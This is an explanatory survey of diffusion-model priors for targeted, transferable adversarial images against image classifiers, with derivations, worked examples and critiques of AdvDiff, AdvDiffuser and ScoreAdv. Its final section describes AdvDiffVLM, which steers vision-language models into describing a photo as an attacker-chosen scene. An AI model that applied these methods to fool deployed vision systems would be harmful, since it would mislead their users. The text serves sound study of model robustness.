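# Diffusion models as priors for targeted adversarial images that transfer between classifiers

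## Targeted transfer and the diffusion models used to seek it

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most of this field tests classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs for which the usual list has 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and barometer. An adversarial image is a picture made so that a classifier mislabels it but a person would still label it correctly. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a wrong class the attacker chose in advance, such as "speed-limit sign" for a picture of a stop sign.

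An attacker often has no access to the classifier they want to fool, so they have to make the adversarial image without it and rely on the image working there too. Researchers call this transfer. Targeted transfer, in which the unseen classifier must output one particular wrong class, is hard, and since about 2023 some researchers have tried using diffusion models to achieve it. These are image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step. A pretrained diffusion model contains a lot of information about what photographs look like. Used as a diffusion prior, it keeps the adversarial image close to the pictures it has learned to produce, which should keep the image looking natural. It is much less obvious that this should help with targeted transfer.

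### Surrogates, victims and two counts of success

Attackers build most of these images with gradients. The gradient of a class probability with respect to the pixels shows how to change the pixels to raise that probability fastest, and computing it requires the network's weights. The surrogate model is the classifier whose gradients the attacker uses, and the victim model is the classifier that receives the finished image. A test is white-box if the attacker had full access to the victim, which usually means the surrogate and victim are the same network, and black-box otherwise. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks by what the attacker can get from the victim: its class scores, only its final label, or nothing, in which case the attacker has to rely on transfer.

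Two different rates go by the name of success. Take $N$ finished images $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$ and chosen targets $t_i$, and a victim $f$. The misclassification rate $M$ and the targeted success rate $T$ are

$$M=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i)\neq y_i\big),\qquad T=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i)=t_i\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Since the target is never the true class, $T$ cannot exceed $M$, but it can fall far below it. Suppose an attacker starts from ten photographs of goldfish and wants "barometer". The victim still reports goldfish for two of the finished images, reports barometer for one, and spreads the other seven over oranges, starfish and anemone fish. Then $M$ is 80% and $T$ is 10%. An "attack success rate" of 80% would be correct under the usual definition, and the attacker would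 have failed nine times out of ten.

The denominator can also differ. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines transfer as a conditional probability, because a joint probability would also depend on how accurate the two models are and how well the attack worked on the surrogate. If the surrogate had classified only five of the ten goldfish images as barometers, and the one image that the victim classified as a barometer was among those five, the rate conditional on surrogate success would be 20%.

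Wang and colleagues ran several attacks in both untargeted and targeted versions, and their results give a sense of how far apart the two success rates are in practice. All the attacks below use ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, as the surrogate, compute gradients on altered copies of the image, and change no pixel by more than 16 on the 0–255 scale. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer, which has a quite different design.

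| Attack, and how it alters the copies | VGG-16, untargeted | VGG-16, targeted | ViT, untargeted | ViT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM (mixes in other visual styles) | 90.2% | 14.9% | 56.7% | 3.4% |
| DeCoWA (elastic warping) | 98.7% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 7.2% |
| BSR (shuffles and rotates blocks) | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| OPS (random operators and noise) | 98.8% | 19.7% | 90.6% | 13.0% |
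| L2T (learned mix of alterations) | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |

The targeted attacks did worse than the untargeted ones despite running for 300 gradient steps instead of 10. The benchmark gives a formula only for the misclassification rate, but the targeted columns must count how often the victim predicts the target class, since a victim hardened by training on adversarial images misclassifies roughly 40% of the pictures under even the weakest untargeted attacks, yet the targeted runs of STM, DeCoWA, BSR and L2T score 0.2% or less against it. OPS breaks this pattern with 45.2% on the hardened network, more than twice its result on the ordinary VGG-16, and that row is hard to interpret. L2T's 80.5% is more interesting because it shows that targeted attacks can transfer well between ordinary networks without a generative model.

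### Why a chosen class transfers poorly

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, each with one label. An untargeted attack succeeds if it moves an image out of the region of its true class, so with 1,000 classes, any of the 999 wrong labels will do. A targeted attack must move the image into the region of one chosen label, and the attacker cannot inspect the network's boundaries.

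Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, were the first to measure the difference between targeted and untargeted transfer on networks of ImageNet size. They took 100 photographs that five networks all classified correctly and gave each a target class far in meaning from the true one. When they used one network as the surrogate, that network classified every targeted image as its target, while any of the other four did so for between 0% and 4% of the images. Allowing larger pixel changes did not help. The other networks misclassified 61% to 95% of untargeted images with changes of about the same size.

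Liu and colleagues' plots of the label regions suggest why. They plotted a plane of image space through a photograph of an anemone fish, along the gradient of one network and a random direction. The boundary around the true class was in nearly the same place for all five networks, so an image that left the region in one tended to leave it in the rest. Further out, the networks assigned different labels, even the three versions of ResNet. No network had more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in the plane, so most target labels did not appear there at all. This is one plane through one photograph, so it illustrates the problem rather than proving it, but they also found over many images that the gradients of different networks are almost perpendicular. When they optimised against four networks at once and tested on the fifth, the target label transferred in 11% to 46% of cases. For one such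 image, they plotted the label regions of the network they had left out and found a target region with almost the same centre, but much smaller.

Attacks that query the victim model directly face the same obstacle. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) similarly explains that a direction that leads to the target class in one model may miss it in another because the models' boundaries differ in shape and extent.

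Optimisation makes an attack transfer less well, because the attack fits the quirks of the surrogate. Wang and colleagues report this effect for two of the simplest untargeted attacks. One large gradient step from ResNet-50 produced errors on 49.2% of images for ResNet-50 and 54.6% for VGG-16. Ten smaller steps raised the error rate for ResNet-50 to 99.6% and lowered it for VGG-16 to 36.5%. The gap is larger for targeted attacks. In *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues tested the Logit attack, which raises the raw score of the target class over many iterations. It reached the target on 99.6% of images for its surrogate, Inception-v3, but on only 0.6% to 6.5% for nine other networks.

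They argue that a targeted perturbation works by adding features of the target class, and that attacks limited to a surrogate classifier add too few of these features or leave them incomplete. To illustrate this, they masked the buttons in a picture of a trench coat, and ResNet-152 then classified it as a lab coat with a probability of 0.80. If this explanation is right, a generator that has learned what barometers look like might supply the missing features. But adding more barometer features to a picture of a goldfish also weakens the claim that a person would still see a goldfish.

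### Three sets of adversarial images

That claim about what a person would say needs a definition. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, write $\mathcal{I}$ for all allowable images, $\mathcal{N}$ for the natural ones among them, and $o(x)$ for the label that an ideal human labeller would give. With $B$ as the limit on pixel change, the three kinds of adversarial image are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{norm-bounded: }&\{x+\delta\in\mathcal{I}:\;x\in\mathcal{N},\ \|\delta\|_p\le B,\ f(x+\delta)\neq o(x+\delta)\}\\ \text{unrestricted: }&\{x\in\mathcal{I}:\;f(x)\neq o(x)\}\\ \text{natural: }&\{x\in\mathcal{N}:\;f(x)\neq o(x)\}.\end{aligned}$$

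For a targeted attack, the condition $f(x)\neq o(x)$ becomes $f(x)=t\neq o(x)$. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and most papers use the largest change to any single pixel. Under the common limit of 16, a pixel with value 120 must stay between 104 and 136. Natural adversarial examples are unaltered photographs that a classifier gets wrong. Several classifiers often misclassify the same photograph, perhaps because they have learned the same misleading cues.

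The sets are nested, since a natural example is a norm-bounded one with $\delta=0$, and every norm-bounded image is also unrestricted. "Unrestricted" therefore describes what the attacker was allowed to do, and an unrestricted attack may still produce an image a few grey levels from a clean picture. The nesting depends on the definitions, though. The earlier definition in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) requires a perturbed image to start from a photograph that the classifier gets right, which rules out $\delta=0$. It also admits only images that a person can label, which excludes coloured static.

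### The GAN predecessor

Song and colleagues made the first unrestricted images of this type with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator $g(z,y)$ turns a random vector $z$ and a class $y$ into a picture in a single pass. They left the generator alone and searched for a $z$ that minimised a loss with three parts:

- $-\log f(t\mid g(z,y))$, which falls as the attacked classifier grows more confident in the target $t$
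- a penalty for moving any entry of $z$ more than a small amount from its random start, so that the search does not return the same picture every time
- $-\log c(y\mid g(z,y))$, where $c$ is a separate classifier from the GAN's own training, to hold the picture in the intended class.

A norm-bounded attack takes the true label from the original photograph. An image generated from scratch has no original, so Song and colleagues paid five online workers to label each image and took the majority vote. In an untargeted test on handwritten digits, against two defences with proven resistance to small pixel changes, the workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% and 88.8% of the misclassified images. For the digit 1 the shares were only 48.3% and 57.3%, so people did not see a 1 in about half of those apparent successes.

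Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, trace such failures to the GAN itself. The generator trains only on ordinary random vectors, and pushing a vector along a classifier's gradient makes it unlike them. The vector also has few entries compared with the image, so a small push changes the whole picture. The result may be distorted, or it may be a label flip, in which people see the target class instead of the intended one. Label flips still count toward the targeted success rate because the victim classifier outputs the target class. A diffusion model works on a much larger array over many steps, so each push can be slight. Collins and colleagues add that there is a theoretical basis for perturbing the sampling process in a diffusion model but not in a GAN. Both papers propose their own diffusion attacks and present these arguments more as motivation than as measured results.

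### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training begins by spoiling clean images with noise. In the notation of *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), the noisy version of a clean image $x_0$ at time $t$ is

$$x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise of the same shape as the image. As $t$ runs from 0 to $T$, the weight $\alpha_t$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 and $\sigma_t$ grows, until almost nothing but noise is left. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ then learns to predict the noise. Training minimises the average of $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$ over images, times and noise draws.

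A diffusion model's noise prediction can be converted into the score, the gradient $\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)$, where $p_t$ is the probability density of noisy images at time $t$. The score points towards more probable noisy images, and for a perfectly trained network it equals $-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sigma_t$. A diffusion model can therefore keep an attack near the natural-image manifold, the thin region of pixel space where researchers assume realistic images lie.

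The score also gives an estimate of the clean image, through a result called Tweedie's formula, which the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) uses to connect noise-predicting models with score-based ones. For the noise above it reads

$$\alpha_t\,\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]=x_t+\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\alpha_t}.$$

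For example, a pixel on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white) might have a clean value of 0.5. When $\alpha_t=0.8$ and $\sigma_t=0.6$, a noise draw of −0.5 gives $x_t=0.8\times0.5-0.6\times0.5=0.1$. If the network predicts noise of −0.4 instead of −0.5, the estimate of the clean value is $(0.1+0.6\times0.4)/0.8=0.425$. Using the score gives the same estimate, because the score is $0.4/0.6\approx0.667$ and $(0.1+0.36\times0.667)/0.8$ is also 0.425.

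$\hat{x}_0$ is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so it need not look like any of them. If clean pixels could only be 0.5 or −0.5, with equal chances, a noisy value of 0.1 would make the brighter one more likely by about 56 to 44, and the best estimate would be 0.06, a mid-grey that no clean pixel has. Early in sampling, when noise dominates, the estimate of a whole picture is blurred for the same reason. This matters to an attacker who wants a classifier's output before the picture is finished.

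To generate an image, one draws pure noise $x_T$ and works back to $x_0$. The original sampler, DDPM, adds a little fresh noise at every step. DDIM, a faster sampler that works with the same trained network, can do without the fresh noise. Its deterministic version moves from time $t$ to an earlier time $s$ by recombining the two current estimates at the lower noise level:

$$x_s=\alpha_s\hat{x}_0+\sigma_s\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

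With $\alpha_s=0.9$ and $\sigma_s\approx0.44$, the pixel moves from 0.1 to $0.9\times0.425-0.44\times0.4\approx0.21$.

Because the rule involves no chance, the same starting noise always gives the same image, and one can also run the rule in reverse. DDIM inversion starts from a real photograph and steps towards more noise, ending at a noisy array from which the sampler can rebuild roughly the same photograph. The match is not exact because each step has to use the noise prediction from the previous noise level. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of diffusion-based attacks, defines DDIM inversion as a map from a clean sample to a latent that one can edit and then denoise again.

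Many of the models that attackers use, including Stable Diffusion, add and remove noise in a compressed version of the image, called a latent code. An encoder turns the image into this code, and a decoder turns the denoised code back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 2, a code of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers (16,384 in all) represents a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels, which has 786,432 values. A classifier takes pixels as input, so its gradient has to pass back through the decoder before it can be used to change the code. Changing one position in the code alters a whole patch of the image.

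### Two ways to steer towards a class

A model trained like this produces some realistic image, with no say over which. By Bayes' rule, the score for images of class $y$ is the plain score plus the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x_t)$. Classifier guidance takes the extra term from a separate classifier $p_\phi$ and scales it by a strength $s$:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)+s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t).$$

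In terms of predicted noise, this means replacing $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ with $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-s\,\sigma_t\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t)$. The method assumes a classifier trained on noisy images, but attackers usually want the gradient of an ordinary classifier, which has not been trained on such images and is unreliable on them. Collins and colleagues therefore follow several earlier papers and give the classifier $\hat{x}_0$, the estimate of the clean image, instead of $x_t$.

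Classifier-free guidance needs no classifier. During training the network sometimes receives the class label or text prompt and sometimes an empty one, written $\varnothing$, and sampling exaggerates the difference between its two predictions:

$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

At $w=1$ this is the plain prediction for class $y$. Suppose that for the pixel above the network predicts −0.4 without the label and −0.5 with it. At $w=3$ the guided prediction is −0.7, and the clean estimate goes from 0.425 to 0.65. Guidance strengths are not always comparable between papers. Dai and colleagues give this formula when they introduce the method, but their algorithm uses $(1+w)$ in place of $w$, so the same value of $w$ gives a strength one higher in the algorithm than in the formula.

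Guided sampling departs from the process that the network was trained on, so its samples are no longer guaranteed to come from the learned distribution. In practice, moderate guidance tends to improve image quality, so almost everyone uses it. An attacker can run the two guidance methods together with different classes, supplying the true class through the prompt and the target class through a surrogate's gradient.

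### Where an attacker can intervene

With a deterministic sampler, the finished image depends only on the starting noise, the prompt, the model's weights and anything added during sampling, and an attacker can target any of these. Changing the starting noise can change the entire composition, but the attacker sees the classifier's output only after a full run of the sampler. Adding a gradient at each denoising step gives feedback throughout the run, though the early feedback is based on blurred estimates of the finished image. AdvDiff changes the starting noise and also adds a gradient at each denoising step.

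The prompt is the least precise control. Changing its words, or the vectors that represent them, changes what the picture shows and can easily cause a label flip. An attacker who starts with a photograph can invert it to a latent code, alter the code and denoise again. This largely preserves the layout and usually the true class, but without a pixel limit someone still has to check that the class hasn't changed.

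Finally, the attacker can retrain the generator to produce adversarial images by default. The extra computation then happens in one round of training instead of for each image. Alotaibi and Ahmed list such a method, based on Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Most of the eighteen image-classifier attacks in their survey leave the weights unchanged and modify the latent code or the denoising steps.

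## Adding a classifier's gradient to the denoising steps

The most direct way to attack with a diffusion prior is to run classifier guidance with the wrong class. For example, the attacker conditions the diffusion model on the label "goldfish" and adds the surrogate's gradient for "barometer" at each denoising step. AdvDiff, by Dai and colleagues, works this way and doesn't require retraining either network. At least one later attack reuses its guided step almost unchanged.

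### AdvDiff step by step

The attacker picks a true class $y$ and a target class, written $y_a$ here because $t$ now stands for time. They draw starting noise $x_T$ once and then run $N$ rounds of the following steps:

1. Predict the noise in $x_t$ with and without the label $y$, combine the two predictions by classifier-free guidance, and take an ordinary denoising step to $x_{t-1}$.
2. Give $x_{t-1}$ to the surrogate $f$, compute the gradient of $\log p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1})$, and add a multiple of it to $x_{t-1}$.
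3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until a finished image $x_0$ remains.
4. Classify $x_0$ with the surrogate and save it if the answer is $y_a$.
5. Correct the starting noise, using the gradient at the finished image, and begin the next round from there.

The updates in steps 2 and 5 are

$$x_{t-1}\leftarrow x_{t-1}+s\,\rho_t^2\,\nabla\log p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1}),\qquad x_T\leftarrow x_T+a\,\sigma_T^2\,\nabla_{x_0}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_0),$$

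where $\rho_t$ is the standard deviation of the fresh noise that DDPM adds at that step, and $s$ and $a$ are strengths that the attacker sets. The attack returns the last image it saved, or nothing if the surrogate never reported the target.

In step 5, AdvDiff takes the gradient with respect to the finished image and adds it directly to the starting noise, which is possible because the two arrays have the same shape. This avoids computing a gradient through every denoising step, which would give the exact effect of the starting noise on the final classification but take much more computation. Dai and colleagues justify the shortcut with a linear approximation around $x_0$, but $x_T$ is almost pure noise and far from $x_0$, so the approximation has little support. They found that more rounds raise the success rate on the surrogate and lower image quality, and that most of the success already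 comes from step 2.

### Deriving the guided step

The update in step 2 has a better justification. In a DDPM step, the sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\rho_t$ and a mean $\mu$ that depends on $x_t$ and $y$. The attacker wants to draw from the same Gaussian but favour images that the surrogate assigns to $y_a$. With $u$ for a candidate value of $x_{t-1}$, Bayes' rule says to multiply the Gaussian by the surrogate's probability for the target, and the strength $s$ enters as a power:

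$$p(u)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|u-\mu\|^2}{2\rho_t^2}\Big)\,p_f(y_a\mid u)^{s}.$$

This is called tilting the Gaussian. Because $p_f$ is a deep network, there is no simple way to sample from the tilted density exactly. But one step covers a short distance, so near $\mu$ a straight line can replace the logarithm of $p_f$:

$$\log p_f(y_a\mid u)\approx\log p_f(y_a\mid\mu)+g\cdot(u-\mu),$$

where $g$ is the gradient at $\mu$. The exponent is now quadratic in $u$, and completing the square gives

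$$-\frac{\|u-\mu\|^2}{2\rho_t^2}+s\,g\cdot(u-\mu)=-\frac{\|u-\mu-s\rho_t^2g\|^2}{2\rho_t^2}+\frac{s^2\rho_t^2\|g\|^2}{2}.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $u$, so normalising the density removes it. The result is a Gaussian of the same width with its mean shifted by $s\rho_t^2g$. Drawing from it is the same as taking the ordinary step and then adding $s\rho_t^2g$. Dai and colleagues compute the gradient at the image they have just drawn instead of at $\mu$, reasoning that the two are close.

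For a single pixel, suppose $\mu=0.20$, $\rho_t=0.10$, $g=3$ and $s=0.7$. The shift is $0.7\times0.01\times3=0.021$, so the new mean is 0.221. To check this, evaluate the left side of the last equation at $u=0.20$ and $u=0.242$, which are equally far from 0.221. It is 0 at the first point and $-0.042^2/0.02+2.1\times0.042=0$ at the second, and the two values should match for a bell curve centred on 0.221. If the fresh noise had put the ordinary draw at 0.25, the guided value would be 0.271.

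Suppose $\rho_t$ has fallen to 0.02 near the end of the run. With the same gradient, the shift is 0.00084, 25 times smaller. The formula therefore gives the surrogate's gradient the most weight early on, when the image is mostly noise.

For ImageNet, Dai and colleagues used the DDIM sampler, which is deterministic and so has no Gaussian to tilt. Instead, they change the predicted noise, as in ordinary classifier guidance, by subtracting $s\,\sigma_t$ times the surrogate's gradient from the classifier-free prediction. The pixel in the earlier DDIM example has a value of 0.1, with $\alpha_t=0.8$, $\sigma_t=0.6$ and a predicted noise of −0.4. If the surrogate's gradient is 0.5 and $s=0.7$, the predicted noise becomes −0.61, the clean estimate rises from 0.425 to about 0.58, and the pixel's next value is about 0.26 instead of 0.21.

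The ImageNet runs took 200 denoising steps per round, with $N=5$, $s=0.7$ and $a=0.5$. They used a latent diffusion model, but the published algorithm doesn't show the step that decodes latents into the images the surrogate needs.

### How well AdvDiff transfers

AdvDiff succeeded 99.8% of the time on its surrogate, ResNet-50. Dai and colleagues then tested the images on networks the attack had not used. They also tested a version with no target class, which uses $-\nabla\log p_f(y\mid x)$ as the gradient to push the image away from its true class.

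| Victim | AdvDiff, towards a target | AdvDiff, away from the true class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 20.5% | 52.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 14.9% | 42.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 35.8% | 60.9% |
| ViT-B | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| DeiT-B | 17.6% | 58.5% |
| BEiT | 78.8% | 81.5% |

All of these figures are misclassification rates, even in the column for the targeted version, because Dai and colleagues measured success "under untargeted attack settings". The targeted success rate on ResNet-152, which they do not report, is therefore at most 20.5% and could be close to zero.

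Some of these errors may not be due to the attack, since a victim will also misclassify some unattacked images from the same diffusion model, and the transfer tables have no row for those. BEiT is the clearest case, because it misclassified about four in five images whichever way the attack pushed them. Song and colleagues' GAN attack, which Dai and colleagues reran with a stronger generator, also did better than the targeted AdvDiff on ResNet-152 (30.8%), Inception-v3 (35.3%) and ViT-B (30.1%). However, label flips count as errors in this test, and the GAN produces more of them. When 20 people looked for label flips among handwritten digits, they flagged 425 of 1,000 for the GAN and 102 of 1,000 for AdvDiff. There was no such study for ImageNet.

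Dai and colleagues attribute the targeted version's poor transfer to the victim classifiers' different decision boundaries. This explanation is consistent with Liu and colleagues' 2016 plots of the label regions.

I think the loss function may also matter, although that is only an inference from the formula.

The gradient of $\log p_f(y_a\mid x)$ shrinks as the attack succeeds. With respect to the raw score of the target class, it equals $1-p_f(y_a\mid x)$, which is 0.01 once the surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.99. The gradient that pushes away from the true class still has size 0.99 when the probability of that class has fallen to 0.01, so the attack keeps pushing long after the surrogate's prediction has changed. This larger total push may explain part of the gap between the two columns.

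The larger push would also explain the loss of image quality. FID compares the feature statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and a lower score is better. It was 12.3 for the diffusion model without an attack, 16.2 for the targeted version and 22.8 for the version that pushes away from the true class.

### What goes wrong with an ordinary classifier's gradient

The derivation assumes that $p_f(y_a\mid u)$ is a sensible probability for a noisy image $u$. An ordinary classifier has trained only on clean photographs, so its output means very little for most of the run. Dai and colleagues found that guidance in the early steps had little effect for this reason. Yet the picture's overall composition forms in those steps, and the DDPM formula gives them the most weight.

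The paper suggests training a separate classifier on noisy images as future work. This would give better gradients, but a classifier that works on very noisy images has to rely on large shapes. Its gradient would therefore tend to push the image toward an actual barometer, which people might then see.

The second weakness would remain even if the surrogate classified noisy images accurately. Classifier guidance is meant to make the image look more like the target class, but norm-bounded attacks show that a pattern people can hardly see can completely change an ordinary classifier's output. Following the classifier's gradient is likely to produce such a pattern before any part of a barometer, because the pattern requires a much smaller change to the image. Once the surrogate assigns the target a high probability, the gradient fades and guidance has little further effect on the image.

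Dai and colleagues' description of their images supports this. They call the perturbations imperceptible, and for a picture of a mushroom the changes lie mostly along its outline. They also say that AdvDiff combines features from the target class, which is hard to reconcile with an invisible change. If the attack mostly adds a faint pattern fitted to ResNet-50, it should transfer about as badly as other attacks that fit a single surrogate. Dai and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. NatADiff, by Collins and colleagues, changes the guidance to add visible target features to the image.

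Denoising further weakens early guidance, because the diffusion model removes whatever looks like noise, and a faint adversarial pattern looks a lot like it. Patterns added in the last few steps are the most likely to survive, but by then only fine detail can change.

### AdvDiffuser's projected-gradient steps

An earlier attack, Chen, Gao and colleagues' *AdvDiffuser* (2023), runs a small conventional attack inside each denoising step. The method is projected gradient descent, which moves an image along the gradient and, if it has gone too far, pulls it back to the edge of an allowed region. One step of AdvDiffuser goes as follows:

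1. Denoise the current image as usual, conditioned on the true class.
2. Change the result in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss for the true class, using only the sign of the gradient at each pixel.
3. Project the result back into a ball around the denoised image. The radius of the ball is proportional to the noise variance of that step, so it shrinks as the image becomes clean.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 25 times on ImageNet, and stop early if the surrogate no longer reports the true class.
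5. If the attack starts from a photograph, copy its main object back in.

Chen and colleagues use Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that matter most for a classifier's answer, to make a mask $m$. They then compute the next image as $m\odot x^{\text{obj}}_{t-1}+(1-m)\odot z$, where $x^{\text{obj}}_{t-1}$ is the photograph with the right amount of noise added, $z$ is the attacked image and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In a photograph of a goldfish, the fish stays mostly intact while its surroundings change.

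AdvDiff adds the raw gradient once per step, so the adjustment is small wherever the gradient is small. AdvDiffuser uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel moves by the same amount before the projection. Dai and colleagues argue that this disrupts the sampling process, and in their tests AdvDiffuser had an FID of 26.8, compared with AdvDiff's 16.2. They used their own implementation of AdvDiffuser, so the comparison is not entirely independent.

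AdvDiffuser has no target class and stops as soon as the classifier makes any error. Chen and colleagues report only white-box results, in which it reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on ImageNet to 0%. (Their CIFAR-10 table is labelled as attack success rates, but its figure of 0.27% for an undefended network only makes sense as the remaining accuracy.) Dai and colleagues tested transfer and measured misclassification rates of 18.3% on ResNet-152, 20.0% on Inception-v3 and 18.5% on ViT-B. These are close to the results of the targeted AdvDiff, even though AdvDiffuser had the easier task of causing any error.

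### ScoreAdv

*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) combines parts of AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser. Its guided step for classifiers is the same as AdvDiff's DDPM step. It corrects the starting noise at the end of each round and saves an image only if the surrogate classifies it as the target. It also copies in the main object of a reference photograph, an idea from AdvDiffuser.

Huang and Tang find that object with ScoreCAM instead of Grad-CAM. ScoreCAM takes the internal feature maps of a network, enlarges each one to the size of the image and uses it to mask the photograph. It then records the network's score for the true class on each masked photograph. Maps that give high scores get large weights, and the weighted sum of the maps is the final mask. ScoreCAM uses no gradients, which they consider more stable. Replacing it with Grad-CAM lowered the success rate on Inception-v3 from 46.7% to 43.1%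 and raised the FID from 44.9 to 56.8.

The experiments used a diffusion model from OpenAI that works on pixels, with 1,000 denoising steps, three rounds, and one validation photograph for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table below gives each surrogate's average success rate on the nine other networks.

| Surrogate | AdvDiffuser | AdvDiff | ScoreAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.6% | 49.7% | 51.2% |
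| VGG-19 | 40.6% | 43.7% | 50.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 41.4% | 44.4% | 49.8% |
| ViT-B | 46.1% | 50.3% | 57.3% |

Much of ScoreAdv's lead over AdvDiff comes from two victim models, both versions of MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv reached 85.7% and 75.0% on them. Without these two models, ScoreAdv would average 42.5% and AdvDiff 39.8%, reducing the lead from about seven points to about three.

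If these were targeted success rates, they would be remarkable for attacks with a single surrogate. The paper gives some reason to think that they are. Huang and Tang say that they focus on targeted attacks, they define an adversarial image as one that the classifier assigns to the target, and they present the table under the heading "Targeted Attack Performance". But they never define the success rate itself, and other evidence suggests that it counts any error:

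- Several of the attacks in the table, including AdvDiffuser, have no target class in their original form.
- A plain projected-gradient attack from ResNet-50 scores 30.0% on Inception-v3 and 41.4% on one of the Mixers. Targeted transfer from a single network stayed below 7% both in Liu and colleagues' 2016 tests and for the Logit attack.
- AdvDiff scores 47.2% on Inception-v3 and 40.4% on ViT-B with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Dai and colleagues got 14.9% and 17.8% for their targeted version, counting any error, and 42.7% and 36.0% for the version that pushes away from the true class.

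The last comparison is the strongest evidence that the table gives misclassification rates. The rate of target hits should be lower than the rate of all errors, but if the table reported target hits, their rate would be two to three times as high as the error rate for the same attack and surrogate. Different images and settings could explain some of this gap, but the table most likely gives misclassification rates, and it would be a mistake to cite 51.2% as ScoreAdv's targeted transfer rate without confirmation from the code or the authors.

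ScoreAdv also has a version for face recognition, which aims to make a photograph match another person's face. Huang and Tang compute its gradient at $\hat{x}_0$, the estimate of the clean image, because recognition networks train on clean images. The same argument applies to classifiers, but for those they use the noisy image. Transfer was much higher between face networks than between classifiers. With IR152 as the surrogate, 83.9% of the attacks on LFW photographs succeeded on FaceNet and 97.5% on MobileFace. The clean estimate may explain the difference, but so may the different task and networks, and nobody has compared the two gradients with everything else held fixed.

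### Aiming at a description

The target can also be a sentence. A vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in words, so an attacker might want it to describe a photograph of a bird as a child on a skateboard. *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (Guo, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adapts guided denoising to this task and calls the attack AdvDiffVLM.

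The surrogates are four image encoders from CLIP, a family of models that represent images and captions as vectors in a shared space. The attack first turns the target sentence into a picture with Stable Diffusion. It then adds a moderate amount of noise to the original photograph and denoises it. At each step, it adds the gradient of the cosine similarity between the encoders' vectors for the current image and for the target picture. Starting from a partly noised photograph preserves the overall layout and requires fewer denoising steps.

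Each encoder $i$ gets a weight that depends on how fast its similarity $L_i$ has been rising. Since time runs backwards during sampling, $L_i(t+1)$ is the latest value and $L_i(t+2)$ the one before:

$$w_i(t)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(\tau L_j(t+1)/L_j(t+2)\big)}{n\,\exp\big(\tau L_i(t+1)/L_i(t+2)\big)},$$

where $n$ is the number of encoders. With two encoders and $\tau=2$, if the first similarity has just risen by 10% and the second has not changed, the weights are about 0.91 and 1.11. The attack therefore puts more effort into the encoder that is lagging behind, so that it doesn't end up fooling only the easiest one.

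Guo and colleagues also use a mask to restore a small square of the noised photograph at each step. They choose the square's position at random, favoring the important parts of the image, so that the changes spread over the picture instead of collecting in one place. They run the whole process ten times, each time starting from the previous result.

The paper's equations and algorithm each contain a sign error that matters to anyone implementing the method from them. Ordinary guidance uses the score $-\epsilon_\theta/\sigma_t+s\,g$, where $g$ is the gradient towards the target. The equations have a minus sign in front of both terms, which would push away from the target. The algorithm has a plus sign in front of both, which would add noise instead of removing it. Given the results, the code presumably has both signs right.

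An attack succeeds if the model's description mentions the main object of the target sentence. Unlike a misclassification rate, this criterion measures whether the attacker got what they wanted, but it is lenient. For the target "A man holding two plates of food while smiling", Guo and colleagues show one model's answer, a man holding an apple and a basket with a crab inside, as a success.

The next table compares AdvDiffVLM with the paper's adaptation of AdvDiffuser and with SIA-CWA, the best of the norm-bounded attacks tested. All three use the same four encoders.

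| Victim | AdvDiffuser | SIA-CWA | AdvDiffVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 10.4% | 51.8% | 66.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.6% | 47.8% | 58.6% |
| LLaVA | 27.4% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
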